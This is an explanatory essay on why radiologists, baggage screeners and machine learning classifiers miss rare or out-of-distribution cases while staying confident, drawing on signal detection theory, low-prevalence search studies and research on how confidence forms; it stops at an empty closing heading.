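# Rare and unfamiliar inputs: why experts and AI models miss them, and why confidence does not warn of it

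## Rare, unfamiliar and out-of-distribution: what the terms mean

People and machine learning models (programs that learn a task from examples) both make more mistakes on cases they have rarely encountered. A radiologist may overlook a type of tumour seen once in a career. An image classifier, which sorts pictures into fixed categories, may assign a picture of something entirely new to one of those categories. Confidence often falls much less than accuracy on such cases, so people acting on the answer get little warning that it is poor.

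Psychologists and computer scientists both study the problem, but they mostly don't share a vocabulary. Psychologists study how people search images for things that are seldom there, such as weapons in baggage X-rays or cancers in mammograms. Computer scientists study "out-of-distribution detection", a term that *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) traces to 2017. Both groups also use everyday words like "rare" and "unfamiliar", often interchangeably, although the words describe different things.

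### Four properties of a case

A rare case is uncommon, either in the world or in the stream of work being examined. The usual measure is prevalence, the share of cases that contain the target. If 50 radiographs in 10,000 show a certain tumour, its prevalence is 0.5%, no matter who reads them. The long tail is the many kinds of case that are each rare but together make up a noticeable share of the total. For example, a hospital that sees each of several hundred unusual diseases about once a year will see at least one of them on most days.

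An unfamiliar case is one that a particular person or model has had little exposure to. Radiology residents, who are doctors in specialist training, learn largely from whichever patients come in while they are on duty. *Study Shows AI Tool Can Help Identify Training Gaps for Radiology Residents* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) quotes an estimate that 29 of 30 cases in a resident's day will be routine. *Using AI to Increase Residents’ Exposure to Important Pathologies* (McKee, 2024) describes how a team at NYU Langone Health in New York counted residents' exposure. Specialists listed 140 important pathologies, and the language model GPT-4 sorted the cases each resident had seen against that list. For a model, exposure is the number of similar examples in its training data, which is easy to look up in a small labelled dataset but almost impossible to know for a model that learned from much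 of the internet.

An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source or class than the model's training data. Yang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shift, covariate and semantic. In covariate shift, the input's appearance changes but the possible answers stay the same, as when a classifier trained on photographs receives a sketch. In semantic shift, the input belongs to a class that was absent from training, as when somebody uploads a selfie to a food classifier. If the training data follow a joint distribution P(X,Y) over inputs X and labels Y, covariate shift changes only P(X), while semantic shift changes both P(Y) and P(X). *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent, so an input can show both at once, as a sketch of a bicycle would for a model trained only on photographs of cars.

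The two shifts call for different behaviour. A sketch of a car still has a right answer, and one normally hopes the model will find it. For a new class every available answer is wrong, and the best the model can do is decline. (Yang and colleagues make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where they would have a model reject anything that departs from its training data, changed appearance included.)

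New classes can also look very much like old ones. Dietterich (2021), in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence Part 3*, gives the example of a classifier that identifies stream insects to check the health of the water. It had 54 classes, but the United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insect, and the nets also bring up pebbles, leaves and trash. Insects outside the 54 classes are caught in the same net and photographed by the same camera as the others. Dietterich thinks this is far closer to real use than the common laboratory test in which a model learns handwritten digits and is then shown pictures of clothing, since a postal-code reader would not be given clothing to read.

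An input is merely difficult when the evidence does not settle the answer, however much experience the observer has. Dietterich's list of threats to a classifier separates difficulty from other threats. An input is difficult if it lies near the boundary between two classes or in a region where the training labels are unreliable. It is unfamiliar if it lies where training data are thin. The list also includes inputs whose class is missing from the training data.

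These properties often arrive together, but each can occur without the others:

- **Rare.** One person in a million has a certain bone tumour, and every such patient goes to the same referral centre. The specialist there sees it monthly, and it has textbook signs.
- **Unfamiliar.** A resident on the first day of a musculoskeletal rotation meets a plain wrist fracture. Emergency departments see them daily, but this resident has hardly seen any.
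- **Out-of-distribution.** A hospital buys a new X-ray machine whose images have a different contrast. A model that learned from thousands of pneumonias now gets another clear pneumonia, from a source it has no data on.
- **Difficult.** An examiner with twenty years' practice looks at an ultrasound image of a lump in the parotid, a salivary gland in front of the ear. Benign and malignant lumps there can look alike, as Pillong, Walzer and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound*, point out, and hundreds of earlier cases may not help with this one.

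### Noticing and being right

Signal detection theory is the standard way to measure noticing. Every case gives the observer some amount of internal evidence that the target is present. The evidence is noisy, so cases with the target produce more of it on average, but the two ranges overlap. The observer says "present" whenever the evidence exceeds some cut-off, the criterion. A "present" answer is a hit if the target is there and a false alarm if it is not; an "absent" answer is a miss or a correct rejection. From the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F one can work out two numbers:

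d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the evidence separates cases with the target from cases without it. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the observer requires before saying "present". (Doctors use "sensitivity" for the hit rate alone, which moves with the criterion. In signal detection theory the word means d′, which in the standard model does not.)

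Suppose a baggage screener catches 84% of weapons and raises a false alarm on 16% of harmless bags. That gives a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. A second screener who catches only 50% of weapons but raises false alarms on just 2.3% of harmless bags also has a d′ of about 2, with a c of 1. Both distinguish weapons from harmless bags equally well, but the second misses more weapons because they need stronger evidence to raise an alarm. To explain the low-prevalence effect, the rise in the share of targets that people miss when targets become rare, researchers have to establish whether d′ or c changed.

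A radiologist can notice a shadow and still get the diagnosis wrong, for example by calling a tumour a cyst. *Cone Beam CT Features and Oral Radiologist's Decision-making of Arrested Pneumatization* sets out the terms radiologists use: in a perceptual error the reader fails to see the abnormality, and in a cognitive error the reader sees it but misinterprets it. To judge whether an answer is correct, researchers need an outside standard, such as the laboratory examination of tissue that Pillong and colleagues used for parotid lumps. The two errors are harder to tell apart in a classifier, because it outputs a single label, and a wrong label does not show whether the classifier failed to detect the relevant feature or detected it but gave it too little weight.

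### Confidence

Confidence is the probability of being right that a person states, or that a model states or assigns. People tend to confuse three of its properties. Level is the average confidence across answers. Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Resolution is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever the average level.

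Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, have an example that pulls calibration and resolution apart. Somebody answers general knowledge questions and gets 60% right. She gives 90% confidence to every answer that turns out correct and 80% to every answer that turns out wrong. Two formulas put numbers on this:

C = (1/N) Σ N_j (f_j − a_j)²

R = (1/N) Σ N_j (a_j − a)²

Of her N answers, N_j carry the confidence f_j; a_j is the share of those that are right, and a is her overall accuracy. C measures miscalibration, so lower is better, and hers is a poor 0.262. R measures resolution, where higher is better, and hers is 0.24, the most that anyone with 60% accuracy can reach. Her average confidence of 86% is 26 points too high, and yet a listener who knew her habits could throw away every answer she gave at 80% and keep only correct ones. (Fleming and Lau add that more varied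 ratings would raise her resolution further. By their own formula it is already at the ceiling, and wider spacing could only affect her calibration.)

A classifier's confidence usually comes from its last step. For each class the network computes a raw score, the logit, and the softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p_k = exp(ℓ_k) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j)

A classifier with the classes jungle, desert and snow might produce logits of 0, 1 and 4. Their exponentials are 1, 2.7 and 54.6, so snow gets 54.6 out of 58.3, or 94%. Only the differences between logits matter, so logits of −10, −9 and −6 also give snow 94%, even though one might read them as weak evidence for every class. The three classes share the full 100%, leaving nothing for "none of these", which is why *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) calls the results "pseudo-probabilities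 for the familiar categories".

Chatbots can also state their confidence outright. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a radiology test, RadLE 2.0, that records the model's diagnosis, its confidence rating from 0 to 4, and whether it used the option to answer "I don't know". These ratings can show resolution if diagnoses rated 4 are right more often than those rated 1, but measuring calibration also requires assigning a probability to each rating.

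### What it would mean for experience to change noticing but not confidence

Suppose a radiologist catches 50% of tumours of a certain type, and 70% after six months of extra teaching cases. Her stated confidence on the films with these tumours averages 90% both times, so the experience improved her detection without changing her average confidence.

Her false alarm rate still needs checking. If it rose from 5% to 13% over the same months, her d′ has not changed, so she sees no better than before and has only become readier to say "tumour". The phrase "without changing confidence" also needs checking. Her stated confidence stayed at 90%, but her calibration on these films changed because the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 40 points to 20.

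Resolution is harder to interpret because it tends to rise with performance. Fleming and Lau explain why with the extreme case of an observer whose d′ is zero. This observer's correct answers are lucky guesses, which introspection can't distinguish from wrong ones. So, other things equal, a reader whose d′ rises should also get better at telling her right answers from her wrong ones. If her resolution stays flat, that suggests her confidence rests on something other than the evidence she has learned to use. The basic version of the claim is that d′ or c changes with experience while average confidence on the same cases does not. A stronger version adds that resolution does not improve either.

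### When a case only seems familiar

Exposure is what the observer has actually met before. A familiarity signal is an internal cue that the observer has met something before, and it can be wrong. Even when the signal is correct, the observer may not know the answer, just as a person can recognise a face without recalling the name. The table sorts cases by how familiar they seem to the observer, regardless of actual exposure.

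| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Seems familiar** | *Person:* a radiologist recognises an ordinary wrist fracture. *Model:* a digit reader labels a clearly written 3 as a 3. | *Person:* a radiologist takes a rare tumour for the harmless cyst she sees every week. *Model:* a classifier of jungle, desert and snow scenes confidently labels a white house as snow. |
| **Seems unfamiliar** | *Person:* a resident meets a disease she knows only from a textbook, hesitates, and names it correctly. *Model:* a classifier that learned from photographs receives a sketch of a dog and splits its probability among several animals, with "dog" narrowly ahead. | *Person:* a resident cannot place a lesion, guesses wrongly, and says it is a guess. *Model:* an insect classifier receives a species outside its list and gives no class more than 20%. |

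Errors are most dangerous when the case seems familiar. A resident who feels lost can ask a senior colleague, and an image can go to a human reader if the model's confidence is low. But a radiologist who mistakes something else for the kind of cyst she usually sees has no reason to check further.

*Out-of-distribution II*, a tutorial by RBC Borealis, a Canadian bank's AI research group, uses a white house to show how a network can mistake a new thing for a familiar one. To tell jungle, desert and snow apart, a network may need only the average colour of the picture (green, yellow or white). If it keeps only that, its last layer represents a white house and a snowfield the same way, with no trace of the windows or front door. A separate novelty detector that works from the same representation has the same problem. This is the "familiarity hypothesis" behind *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023),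 which holds that a detector that relies only on familiar features will keep missing anomalies whose novelty lies in features the network never learned to represent.

### Ten thousand radiographs

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 radiographs, 50 show a rare tumour. A radiologist is right on 20% of the tumours and 98% of the other 9,950 images, and she says she is 95% confident every time. She gets 10 tumours and 9,751 other images right, for an overall accuracy of 97.6%. Her confidence is therefore 2.6 percentage points too low across the whole set, but 75 points too high on the tumours.

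Tumours make up half a percent of the films, so they barely affect her overall accuracy, which would be 97.5% if she got every tumour wrong and 98.0% if she got every one right. An auditor who pulled 200 films at random would expect to find one tumour. Yet tumours account for 40 of her 239 errors, about one in six. She reports the same confidence for every film, so her resolution is zero and nobody could use her confidence to pick out the films that need a second look.

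Telling her to be less sure about rare tumours would not help much, because on the 40 films she gets wrong, she does not know she is looking at one. She could lower her confidence only if she noticed something, such as a film that looked odd, and a tumour that looks like an ordinary cyst gives her no such cue.

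## Why trained people miss what they seldom see

The low-prevalence effect appears even when rare targets are no harder to see than common ones. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in 2005 with arrays somewhat like baggage-screening images. Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* reports that observers in that study missed 7% of targets when half the arrays contained one, and 30% when one array in a hundred did.

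Psychologists already knew that people who monitor a display for occasional signals miss a larger share of them when signals are infrequent. But those signals are brief, so a momentary lapse of attention can make someone miss one. In a search task like Wolfe's, the picture stays up until the observer answers, and people still miss rare targets even though they can look for as long as they want.

### Airports, clinics and a phone game

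Wolfe's first observers were not professionals, but he and other colleagues later tested newly trained airport screeners and published the results in 2013. Hopkin describes the design in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. Banned objects were scarce in the first three sets of bags, plentiful in the fourth, and scarce again in the last. The screeners did better in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the last. Practice may explain part of this, since the screeners had already searched three sets before the fourth.

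The best evidence from working experts is about mammograms. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 test cases to the ordinary workload of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months. Fifty showed a cancer, and the other fifty had stayed clear of cancer for at least two years. The team invented names and records for the cases, and no radiologist reported recognizing one as a test. Because the cases arrived slowly, they raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%.

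Fourteen radiologists with 5 to 30 years' experience shared this workload, and each test case was read by only one of them. Together they missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Nine months after the clinical phase ended, six of the fourteen read all 100 cases, half of which had cancer, in a single session of about three hours. They missed 12% of the cancers on average. Every cancer missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six, and seven of the 15 were found by all six.

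The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the session, the radiologists knew they were in an experiment, and nobody's treatment depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made the radiologists less careful, if anything, and so can't explain why they found more cancers. That seems right about motivation, but a clinic might also have more interruptions than a quiet room, and the design cannot rule that out. A cleaner experiment is hard to design because radiologists would notice at once if half of their screening patients had cancer, and a laboratory version at 1% would need thousands of normal films.

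In an earlier laboratory study, published in 2003, David Gur and colleagues reported that prevalence did not change how well radiologists' ratings separated diseased from healthy cases, measured across all possible criteria. In a 2008 reanalysis, they found that the ratings themselves did shift with prevalence. As Evans and colleagues point out, this fits radiologists changing their criterion for calling a case diseased without getting worse at telling diseased cases from healthy ones, and such a change is enough to make a radiologist miss more cancers.

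One kind of target can also be rare while targets in general are fairly common. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. Of the game's 78 illegal items, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted these 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. The relationship is logarithmic, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowers the detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

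Radiology also has ultra-rare items. Cancer appears in about 0.5% of mammograms, but architectural distortion, one sign of it, appears in fewer than 0.05%. The game data are imperfect evidence about rarity because a player who has seldom seen an item has also had little chance to learn what it looks like in an X-ray, so some of those misses are probably due to unfamiliarity.

### Where the extra misses come from

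In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) found that observers' criterion and the time they took to say "absent" both changed with prevalence, while their sensitivity (d′) did not. They concluded that the effect has two causes: when targets are rare, people demand more evidence from each item they examine, and they lower their quitting threshold, the point at which they give up searching.

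Some of the best evidence for the stricter criterion comes from experiments that changed what people were asked. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe an experiment by Taylor and colleagues, who asked people which item in the array most resembled the target, with no option to say "absent". The low-prevalence effect disappeared, and when there was a target, people frequently picked it. Gillies and Kosovicheva then added a second step, in which people said whether the item they had picked was a target, and the effect came back. So at least some of the time, people can pick out the right object and then wrongly decide that it isn't a target.

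Eye-tracking evidence supports the explanation that people miss rare targets because they stop searching too early. The review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers look at fewer objects as targets become rarer. In one experiment with targets on 10% of trials, Peltier and Becker found that observers had never looked at the target in 76% of misses.

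It is hard to tell from hit and false alarm rates alone whether someone stopped searching early or demanded more evidence. Somebody who examines half of a bag is less likely to find a knife, but also less likely to mistake an umbrella handle for one. Both rates fall, so the calculated criterion may be stricter while d′ changes little.

People miss rare targets even when they have no way to stop searching early, which suggests that early stopping is not the main cause of the low-prevalence effect. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, had observers watch letters drift across a screen without a break for 24 minutes and press a key when they saw the target. Detection was worse than with still pictures, but the low-prevalence effect was about as large. In a second experiment, people looked for two letters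 at once, one appearing 10% of the time and the other 40%. Giving up early on a display should hurt detection of both letters equally, but people missed the rarer one more often in both still and moving displays.

Becker and colleagues suggest that rarity changes an activation threshold, which is roughly how promising an item must look before it attracts attention. This would also explain why people never look at many of the targets they miss. Attempts to make people search more thoroughly have also mostly failed. People still miss rare targets when they have to wait before answering, or when an eye tracker shows them which parts of the picture they haven't looked at.

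In 2007, Fleck and Mitroff suggested a more hopeful explanation, that observers often see the rare target but have already pressed the "absent" key out of habit. They asked 20 young adults to look for tools among pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Half could reverse their last answer by pressing an extra key during the next trial.

| Prevalence | Missed without a correction key | Missed with a correction key |
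|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Without their corrections, the people with the extra key would have missed 8%, 19% and 27% of targets, much like the others. Misses accounted for 94% of the corrections. Even people without the key slowed down by an average of 161 milliseconds after missing a rare target, although nobody had told them of the mistake, so some of them evidently knew they had made one.

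Fleck and Mitroff's data do not fully support their conclusion that prevalence has no influence on errors when people can correct them. Each group had only ten people, and misses in the correction group still rose from 4% to 10%, a difference too small for such a sample to confirm or dismiss. When Michael Van Wert, Todd Horowitz and Jeremy Wolfe later allowed correction in a search of X-ray luggage images, it did not remove the effect. This may be because a knife in a cluttered bag is harder to recognise just after a hasty key press than a tool on a white background. Fleck and Mitroff themselves doubted that haste matters much in radiology, where a reader typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, compared with less than three seconds per picture in their experiment.

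The newest proposal is that people miss rare targets because they get bored and their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a T among Ls, with the T present on either 10% or 50% of trials. After a quarter of the trials, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or about something else. People whose minds had wandered were less accurate. For trials with a target, the statistical model that best predicted accuracy included mind wandering but not prevalence.

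Dewis and colleagues do not go as far as that model. They think prevalence acts partly through mind wandering and partly directly, but even this may overstate the role of mind wandering. They did not induce mind wandering, so they cannot show whether it came before the misses. A person who notices the T just after pressing "absent", as Fleck and Mitroff's observers often did, might reasonably report that their mind had been elsewhere. The rare-target group also did not clearly report more mind wandering than the other group on trials without a target, which made up 90% of its trials. Mind wandering was also associated with slower "absent" responses, whereas people searching for rare targets respond "absent" faster.

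Rarity can also make people less strict about what they count as a target, depending on whether they get feedback. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, showed people single dots on a scale from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. After 200 trials, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%. People told after each answer whether they were right became more reluctant to say "blue", while those without feedback began to call more of the in-between dots blue. The ability to tell blue from purple hardly changed in either group.

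Lyu and colleagues attribute this to what people can keep track of. With feedback, people notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they say "blue" less often. Without it, they notice only that they rarely say "blue" any more, so they compensate by saying it more. But Fleck and Mitroff, Dewis and colleagues, and Becker and colleagues in their 2024 experiments all found the low-prevalence effect in visual search without giving feedback, so feedback isn't necessary for the effect there. The explanation may apply mainly to judging one item at a time. Even in that kind of task, people who had just had feedback tended to stay strict after it stopped, and trained screeners may also stay strict when they move from the classroom to the checkpoint.

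### Whether the misses are sensible

Evans and colleagues think the low-prevalence effect is usually adaptive. A person who thinks they have seen a flying saucer is probably wrong, so it makes sense for them to demand strong evidence before reporting it. Signal detection theory offers a way to check the limits of this argument.

Take an observer with a d′ of 2 who wants to make as few mistakes as possible. Let x be the strength of her evidence, measured from the point halfway between the average for cases without a target and the average for cases with one. In the standard model, evidence of strength x is exp(d′x) times as likely to come from a case with a target as from a case without. If a share p of all cases contain the target, the odds that this one does are

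exp(d′x) × p / (1 − p)

When both kinds of mistake cost the same, she should say "present" whenever these odds are above 1. When the costs differ, she should say it whenever the odds are above the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. Solving for x gives the best criterion:

c = (1/d′) × ln[ (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss) ]

Her miss rate is then Φ(c − d′/2), where Φ(z) is the share of the standard normal distribution below z. Her false alarm rate is Φ(−c − d′/2).

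At 50% prevalence with equal costs, c is 0 and she misses 16% of targets. At 2% prevalence, (1 − p)/p is 49, c rises to 1.95, and she misses 83%, although her eyesight has not changed.

Moving her criterion this way does minimize her mistakes. In 10,000 cases, 200 of them with a target, she makes about 180. If she had kept her criterion at 0, she would have made almost 1,600, nearly all of them false alarms. But a person who answered "absent" every time without looking would make only 200, so judged by the number of mistakes, looking at the cases helps very little.

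Few people would want a screener like that, because most people think a missed bomb is worse than an unnecessary bag search. The next table keeps d′ at 2 and prevalence at 2% and changes only the weight given to a miss.

| Cost of a miss, counted in false alarms | Targets missed | False alarm rate | Misses in 10,000 cases | False alarms in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 0.2% | 166 | 16 |
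| 10 | 42% | 3.6% | 84 | 356 |
| 49 | 16% | 16% | 32 | 1,555 |
| 100 | 9% | 26% | 17 | 2,548 |

At 2% prevalence, if a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion is the same as at 50% prevalence with both errors equally bad. If a miss is even worse than that, the observer should be readier to say "present" than she was when targets were common. So the adaptive argument can justify the low-prevalence effect for flying saucers without justifying it for cancers.

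Real observers don't follow the formula closely. The average miss and false alarm rates of Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers who had no correction key give a d′ of about 3.7 at all three prevalences, though this figure is rough because each block produced fewer than ten false alarms. An ideal observer with that d′ who weighted misses and false alarms equally would miss 3% of targets at 50% prevalence and 21% at 2%. The volunteers missed 10% and 31%, even though the instructions described missing a tool as the thing to avoid. They were more cautious about reporting a tool, or more hasty, than its rarity could justify.

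If the mammographers erred at all, they erred in the other direction. In the clinic, where prevalence was 1%, they missed 30% of the cancers and raised false alarms on 20% of the healthy cases, which gives a d′ of 1.4 and a criterion of 0.16. That criterion is ideal at 1% prevalence for someone who considers a missed cancer about 80 times as bad as a false alarm. In the laboratory, where prevalence was 50%, they missed 12% and raised false alarms on 27%, which gives a d′ of 1.8 and a criterion of −0.28. If they had kept the same 80-to-1 weighting there and used the ideal criterion for it, they would have called 94% of the healthy cases suspicious.

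The radiologists adjusted to prevalence, but by far less than an observer would have who calculated the best criterion and gave misses and false alarms the same relative weight throughout. These numbers are uncertain because the difference in false alarms was not statistically significant, and treating fourteen readers with different habits as one observer tends to lower d′. Whether the radiologists were too strict in the clinic depends on whether one missed cancer is worse than about 80 needless recalls, a question psychology can't settle.

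Rewards can reduce the effect of rarity, but not enough to cancel it. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when every target carried the same reward. When reward and prevalence conflicted, prevalence had the stronger influence. According to Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, searchers also can't solve the problem by telling themselves that a rare target is important. The article suggests that low prevalence may explain about half of the cancers that screening misses. That seems a large claim to base on 50 test cases, all chosen by the researchers.

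### What nobody asked them to look for

A screener looking for guns knows her target, but radiologists also come across incidental findings, which are abnormalities unrelated to the reason for the scan. *How did I miss that?* describes a laboratory imitation of this, in which people searched for specific objects and, at the same time, for anything in certain broad categories. When category targets made up 20% of all targets, people missed 37.5% of them and only 5% of the specific objects. The difference disappeared only when category targets were four times as common as specific ones.

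In an experiment by Trafton Drew and colleagues, 83% of radiologists searching chest CT scans for lung cancer missed a picture of a gorilla that the researchers had added. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, which means failing to notice something unexpected but fully visible because attention is on another task. One could object that the experiment tested a skill radiologists don't need, since their work doesn't involve finding gorillas.

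Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021), in *The invisible breast cancer*, answered this objection with a real abnormality. They asked 50 radiologists, about half of them still in training, to mark every lung nodule of 3 mm or more on a series of chest CT scans. The last scan also showed enlarged lymph nodes and a breast mass 9.1 cm across, about 30 times the size of the smallest nodules. The mass was visible on 17 of the 66 slices. Afterwards the researchers asked whether the scan had shown signs of breast cancer or enlarged lymph nodes. Thirty-three radiologists (66%) said no about the breast cancer, and 15 (30%) said no about the lymph nodes.

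The true miss rate for the mass may be a little higher. Three of the 17 who said yes to the direct question had just answered "no" when asked whether that scan seemed different or whether they had noticed anything else medically relevant on it, so the direct question may have prompted them.

The mass was not hard to see. When Williams and colleagues showed the same scan to 30 other radiologists with a checklist of possible findings, only one (3%) missed it. But the checklist included "a breast mass", so the result shows how radiologists perform when they know that a breast mass is a possible answer. An open request to report anything unusual might not have worked as well.

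The radiologists who missed the mass had practised for about as long as those who found it, were about as good at finding nodules, and were no less likely to specialise in chest imaging. The statistical evidence that the two groups did not differ in years of experience is moderate. The data were too limited to show whether they differed in the number of chest scans they read each week.

Other comparisons favour experts. Drew's team found that people with no medical training missed the gorilla more often than the radiologists did. In 2020, researchers reported that radiologists beat novices at detecting unfamiliar textures, so their skill extends beyond diseases they have already seen. These results don't contradict Williams and colleagues. People in a detection task know there is something to detect, and skill then helps even if the pattern is new. Experts may also have more attention to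 spare than beginners, because the main task takes them less effort. Once they have this advantage, more years in the job seem to do little to help radiologists notice what they aren't looking for.

### Failing to look, failing to recognise and misjudging

Radiologists miss abnormalities for different reasons, which a record of the miss does not show. Harold Kundel and colleagues tracked radiologists' eyes in the 1970s and sorted misses into three kinds, which researchers still use. In a search error, the eyes never land on the abnormality. In a recognition error, they land on it but move on within about half a second. In a decision error, the radiologist looks at it for longer and still dismisses it.

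Wolfe (2024) groups search and recognition errors as perceptual errors because the observer can readily identify the target once someone points it out. Pointing out the target may not help with a decision error, because the observer might lack the knowledge to identify it or the image might be ambiguous to anyone.

The time limits are chosen for convenience, and where people look is an imperfect guide to what they are thinking about. A radiologist's eyes can rest on a breast mass for a full second while she is thinking about the nodule next to it. The classification would count this as a bad decision, even though she never considered the mass. Williams and colleagues also tracked radiologists' eyes and found some sign that those who reported the mass had looked at it longer than those who didn't, but the evidence fell short of the standard the researchers had set.

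Researchers can learn more by changing what a radiologist expects without changing the image. In *Seeing isn't necessarily believing*, Fawver, Thomas and colleagues (2020) had 21 radiologists wear mobile eye trackers while dictating their findings on 16 X-ray cases of bones and joints. Some cases came with a patient history that did not match the image, and the researchers reported that these misleading histories biased the radiologists. A false history could lead a radiologist to look at the wrong bone, or change how she interprets a fracture she has looked at directly. Gaze records help distinguish these two effects. Rarity might cause errors in the same two ways, since it also changes what a radiologist expects before seeing the image.

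Training doesn't improve every step of a search equally. In a simulated luggage search, people practised finding knives in X-ray images of cluttered bags over five sessions and became faster and more sensitive. Their eye movements showed that they had not become better at scanning the bags. All the gain in sensitivity came from getting better at recognising a knife once they had looked at it, and they lost some of that gain when the researchers introduced objects they had not practised on.

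## How experts form confidence, and when experience changes it

People can't check an answer against the truth as they give it. Psychologists think they base their confidence on cues that usually accompany a right answer: the question feels familiar, the answer comes quickly, or everything they can think of supports it. These cues work well on ordinary cases, but a rare case that resembles a common one can produce all of them, so a wrong answer can feel certain.

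### When the question feels familiar

Much of the research on familiarity concerns the feeling of knowing, the sense that one knows an answer before retrieving it. In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing*, Reder and Ritter (1992) had people practise unfamiliar arithmetic problems and decide quickly whether they would remember each answer or have to calculate it. People tended to expect to remember the answer when they had often seen the numbers in the problem, even if the operation had changed and the problem was therefore new. Reder and Ritter concluded that the early feeling comes from recognising parts of the question, not from partly retrieving the answer.

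In *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, Schwartz and Metcalfe separated the two influences using word pairs in which the first word was a cue for the second. When people had already seen the cue in an unrelated task, they had a stronger feeling of knowing the missing word but recalled it no more often. Producing the second word themselves during learning, instead of just reading it, improved their recall without strengthening the feeling.

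A rare tumour with the smooth, round outline of a cyst resembles Reder and Ritter's altered problems. The radiologist has seen that outline hundreds of times, so she feels she can read the film, although she has never seen this kind of tumour.

Applying these experiments to diagnosis is an inference, because a feeling of knowing comes before the answer, while confidence in a diagnosis comes after it. *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (Koriat and Levy-Sadot, 2001) proposes a sequence that helps connect the two. The familiarity of the question affects the feeling of knowing first. If the question feels familiar enough, people search their memory, and the amount that comes to mind then strengthens the feeling. On this account, the radiologist might stop searching her memory early if a film looks strange, whereas a film that looks like a cyst would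 start her thinking about cysts.

### When the answer comes quickly

Colleen Kelley and Stephen Lindsay showed in 1993 that people can become more confident in an answer just because it comes to mind easily. They had people read a list of words that included plausible wrong answers before taking a general knowledge test. Someone who had just read "Hickok", for example, might be asked for Buffalo Bill's surname, which was Cody. Reading the wrong answers made people give them more often, faster and with more confidence.

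Speed is normally a sensible cue that an answer is right, since people retrieve well-learned facts faster than half-remembered ones. Koriat, Adiv and Schwarz (2016) describe how people who choose the majority's answer also tend to respond faster and more confidently than those who choose the minority's.

A radiologist who has reported hundreds of cysts will think of "cyst" almost at once, but may take a while to recall the name of a tumour she has read about twice. If ease of recall raises confidence in the clinic as it does in the laboratory, each further cyst she reports could make her slightly more confident when she mistakes that tumour for a cyst.

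### When the considerations agree

Asher Koriat gives the most detailed of the three accounts in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (2012). He assumes that a person choosing between two answers draws a sample of considerations from memory and picks the answer that most of them support. Her confidence depends on how strongly they agree, much like a pollster's confidence in a result, and amounts to an estimate of how likely she would be to choose the same answer with a fresh sample. Koriat adds that the amount of information that comes to mind separately raises her confidence, as a larger sample would raise the pollster's.

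The model explains how a misleading case can make wrong answers more confident than right ones. Suppose four-fifths of the things that radiologists might think of when they see a certain rare tumour point to a cyst. Seven of these considerations come to mind at random, and each radiologist goes with the majority. The chance that she says "cyst" is

Σ C(7,k) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(7−k), for k from 4 to 7, which is about 0.97

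So 97% of radiologists get it wrong, and on average 81% of their considerations support the answer they give. The 3% who correctly say "tumour" do so because an unusual sample came to mind, most often one that split four to three, and on average only 59% of their considerations support their answer. The radiologists who are right should therefore feel less sure than those who are wrong. The majority would be just as confident if the case were actually a cyst that brought the same mixture of considerations to mind.

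*Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (Koriat, 2008) reports that on general knowledge questions, more confident people were more often right when most people got the question right, and more often wrong when most people got it wrong. Koriat (2011) found the same with perceptual judgements, and Koriat and Adiv (2015) review similar results from other kinds of task. Koriat (2024) concludes that confidence tracks how reliably a person would make the same choice again, and tracks its accuracy only indirectly. A radiologist who would call a particular tumour a cyst every time she saw it could therefore be confident in the wrong diagnosis.

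The 80% in the tumour example is invented, and an expert's knowledge may change the mix of considerations. A specialist who has learned one sign that cysts never show could give it more weight than the other six considerations together, which the simple majority rule doesn't allow for. But the sign can make her doubt a diagnosis of a cyst only if it comes to mind.

### Confidence on the hardest cases

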